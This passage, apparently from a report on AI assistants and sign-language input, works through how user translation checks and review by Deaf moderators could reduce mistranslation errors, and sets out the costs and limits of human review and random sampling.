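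Suppose 100 of 1,000 signed messages contain a serious translation error. If a system prompted users to check 80 of those translations and 90 of the 900 accurate ones, it would request 170 checks. If users corrected three-quarters of those 80 errors, 40 of the original 100 would remain. This would greatly help people in distress and people whose messages would otherwise be wrongly blocked. It would do little to prevent misuse, because someone seeking a harmful answer has no reason to correct a translation that makes the request look innocent.

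### Review by Deaf moderators

Moderators fluent in ASL could interpret the facial expressions, use of space and depicting signs that software misses, and recognise regional signs. They would be especially useful for appeals, because they could compare a blocked message with the translation that triggered the block. It is unclear how much they would reduce errors, since even fluent signers can disagree about an ambiguous message, particularly when they haven't seen the earlier conversation.

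Human review is slow and expensive, exposes moderators to disturbing material, and somewhat reduces signers' privacy. An assistant replies within seconds, so moderators would normally see a conversation after the user had read the answer. They would also see only the conversations the system sent them, so they would not see a signed disclosure of abuse that the filters missed.

Random checks would seldom find such cases. If one signed conversation in 10,000 contained a serious failure, a moderator who reviewed 1,000 at random would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. The moderator could learn much more from the 50 requests lost in the paired test, by working out whether the system had misread the signer's eyebrows, the direction of a verb or something else that no hearing developer had thought to check.
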